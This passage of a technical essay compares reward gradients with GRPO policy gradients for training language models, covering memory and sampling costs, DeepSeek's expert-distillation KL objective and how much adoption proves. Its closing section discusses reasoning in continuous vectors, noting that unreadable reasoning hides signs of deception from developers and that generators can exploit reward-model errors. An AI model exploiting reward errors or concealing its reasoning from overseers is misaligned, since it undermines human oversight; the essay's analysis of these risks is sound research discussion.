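| Soft tokens, top 256 only | 2.56 million | 5 MB |
| Soft tokens, vocabulary of 128,000 | 1.28 billion | 2.6 GB |
| One vector per layer, smaller DeepSeek-V4 | 1.76 billion | 3.5 GB |
| One vector per layer, larger DeepSeek-V4 | 4.37 billion | 8.7 GB |

The soft tokens are a minor problem. Dropping improbable tokens loses little, because the softmax multiplies each token's gradient by its probability. Software for distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities, already offers this kind of shortcut (*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

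DeepSeek needed the complete probabilities from more than ten models, but storing them all was "prohibitive", even on disk. Its software therefore stores each model's last internal vector and recalculates the logits from it when required. For a model as wide as the larger DeepSeek-V4, that means storing 7,168 numbers per token instead of about 128,000.

The last two rows of the table concern activations, the intermediate values that backpropagation needs from every layer. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 has 43 layers with vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the larger has 61 layers with vectors of 7,168. Each layer produces several such vectors, so the real total is several times higher than a count of one vector per layer. Ordinary sampling can discard most of these values as soon as it has produced the next token.

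But GRPO needs activations too, because it runs the finished answer through the generator again to calculate its update. This takes about as much generator memory as full backpropagation would. The reward gradient also requires the reward model's activations, which take a moderate amount of extra memory for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The larger difference is in time. Once an answer is complete, GRPO can process all its tokens in parallel. A gradient that passes through the whole generation must be computed one token at a time, from last to first, because the logits for one token can't receive their full gradient until the backward pass has finished with the token after it. A 10,000-token answer therefore takes 10,000 consecutive steps. Avoiding these steps requires stopping the gradient between tokens, which makes the update less accurate.

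### Fast sampling software

Language model developers sample with one program and train with another. DeepSeek's sampler stores each weight in four bits, which speeds up generation and is possible partly because sampling involves no backward pass. When training agents, Z.ai runs the two programs on separate graphics cards and periodically copies the new weights to the sampler. The sampler returns tokens and their probabilities, but not the activations that backpropagation needs.

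Plain Gumbel-softmax requires a rewritten sampler, because the generator has to receive soft tokens as it writes. A straight-through method can work with ordinary samples. The sampler produces real tokens, and the training program runs them through the generator in parallel to recover the logits, then passes the reward model's gradient at each token to the logits for that position.

Alibaba's own software combines a fast sampler with reward gradients. Gao and colleagues generated speech tokens with SGLang, the fast sampler that Chang and colleagues used for text, and passed them to a separate training program that could apply either GRPO or DiffRO. Existing samplers therefore make reward gradients less convenient for text, but not impractical.

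### Gradients from expert models

Although these developers use policy gradients for rewards, DeepSeek uses a more direct gradient to combine its specialists. The model in training, the student, writes an answer, and an expert in the relevant subject calculates its own probabilities for every possible token at each position. Training then lowers

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

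where $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. This gives detailed guidance for every token, and no gradient has to pass through the expert or through the draw of a token.

Suppose the student gives the three candidates after `A2A` probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the expert gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. *GLM-5* describes a version of the method that takes less compute and uses only the token sampled from the student. If that token is "2", its reward is $\log(0.50/0.67) = -0.29$, and the update makes "2" less probable without using the fact that the expert gives the bar line a higher probability than the student does. DeepSeek's version uses all three probabilities. Its developers chose it because using only the sampled token gave noisy gradients and often made training unstable.

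This method suits text better than a reward gradient does, because the expert's probabilities apply to real tokens and need no extrapolation between them. But it requires an expert that is already good at the task, and DeepSeek trains its experts with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The method passes on the resulting improvements, much as Branwen wanted to train a generator on tunes improved by gradient ascent.

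### How much adoption proves

None of this shows that GRPO would beat a reward gradient in a fair comparison on text. Developers also choose methods because the methods are familiar and software for them exists. DeepSeek kept its GRPO settings close to those of its earlier models. Chang and colleagues chose their base model partly because it worked with their existing training software, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full experiments. Familiarity may also have favoured DiffRO at Alibaba, where the team that adopted it for CosyVoice 3 included its inventors.

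Published reports also cover only part of current practice. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* points out that the details of recent advances at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI are not public. Any of these companies might use reward gradients for some purpose, or might have tried them on text and given up without publishing the result.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

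If a model reasoned in continuous vectors and used tokens only for its final answer, backpropagation could pass through its reasoning without having to approximate sampling. A developer could collect good answers, such as tunes that listeners had enjoyed, and backpropagate through the whole chain of reasoning to make those answers more probable. AI safety writers disagree about whether this would make models safer.

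Supporters argue that the method needs no reward model, so there are no reward-model errors for the generator to exploit. They would keep reinforcement learning for tool use and backpropagate only through the reasoning between tool calls. The main objection is that nobody can read the vectors used in place of written reasoning. When a model reasons in writing, some of its computation must pass through text that developers can check for signs of deception, although much of it never appears there.

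Critics also doubt that backpropagation is what would make such a model safer. A policy gradient can optimise the same objective with written reasoning if the reward is the log-probability of the good answer. The two methods then differ in how efficiently they learn and perhaps in which solutions they tend to find, but nobody has shown that backpropagation finds safer ones. Efficiency could still affect safety indirectly, because if the policy gradient needed too many samples, developers might go back to a reward model that the generator can exploit.

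A model trained with a reward gradient can still produce readable reasoning, because with a straight-through method it writes real words. SofT-GRPO used a policy gradient to train models to reason in soft tokens, so black-box reinforcement learning can also produce reasoning that is harder to read.
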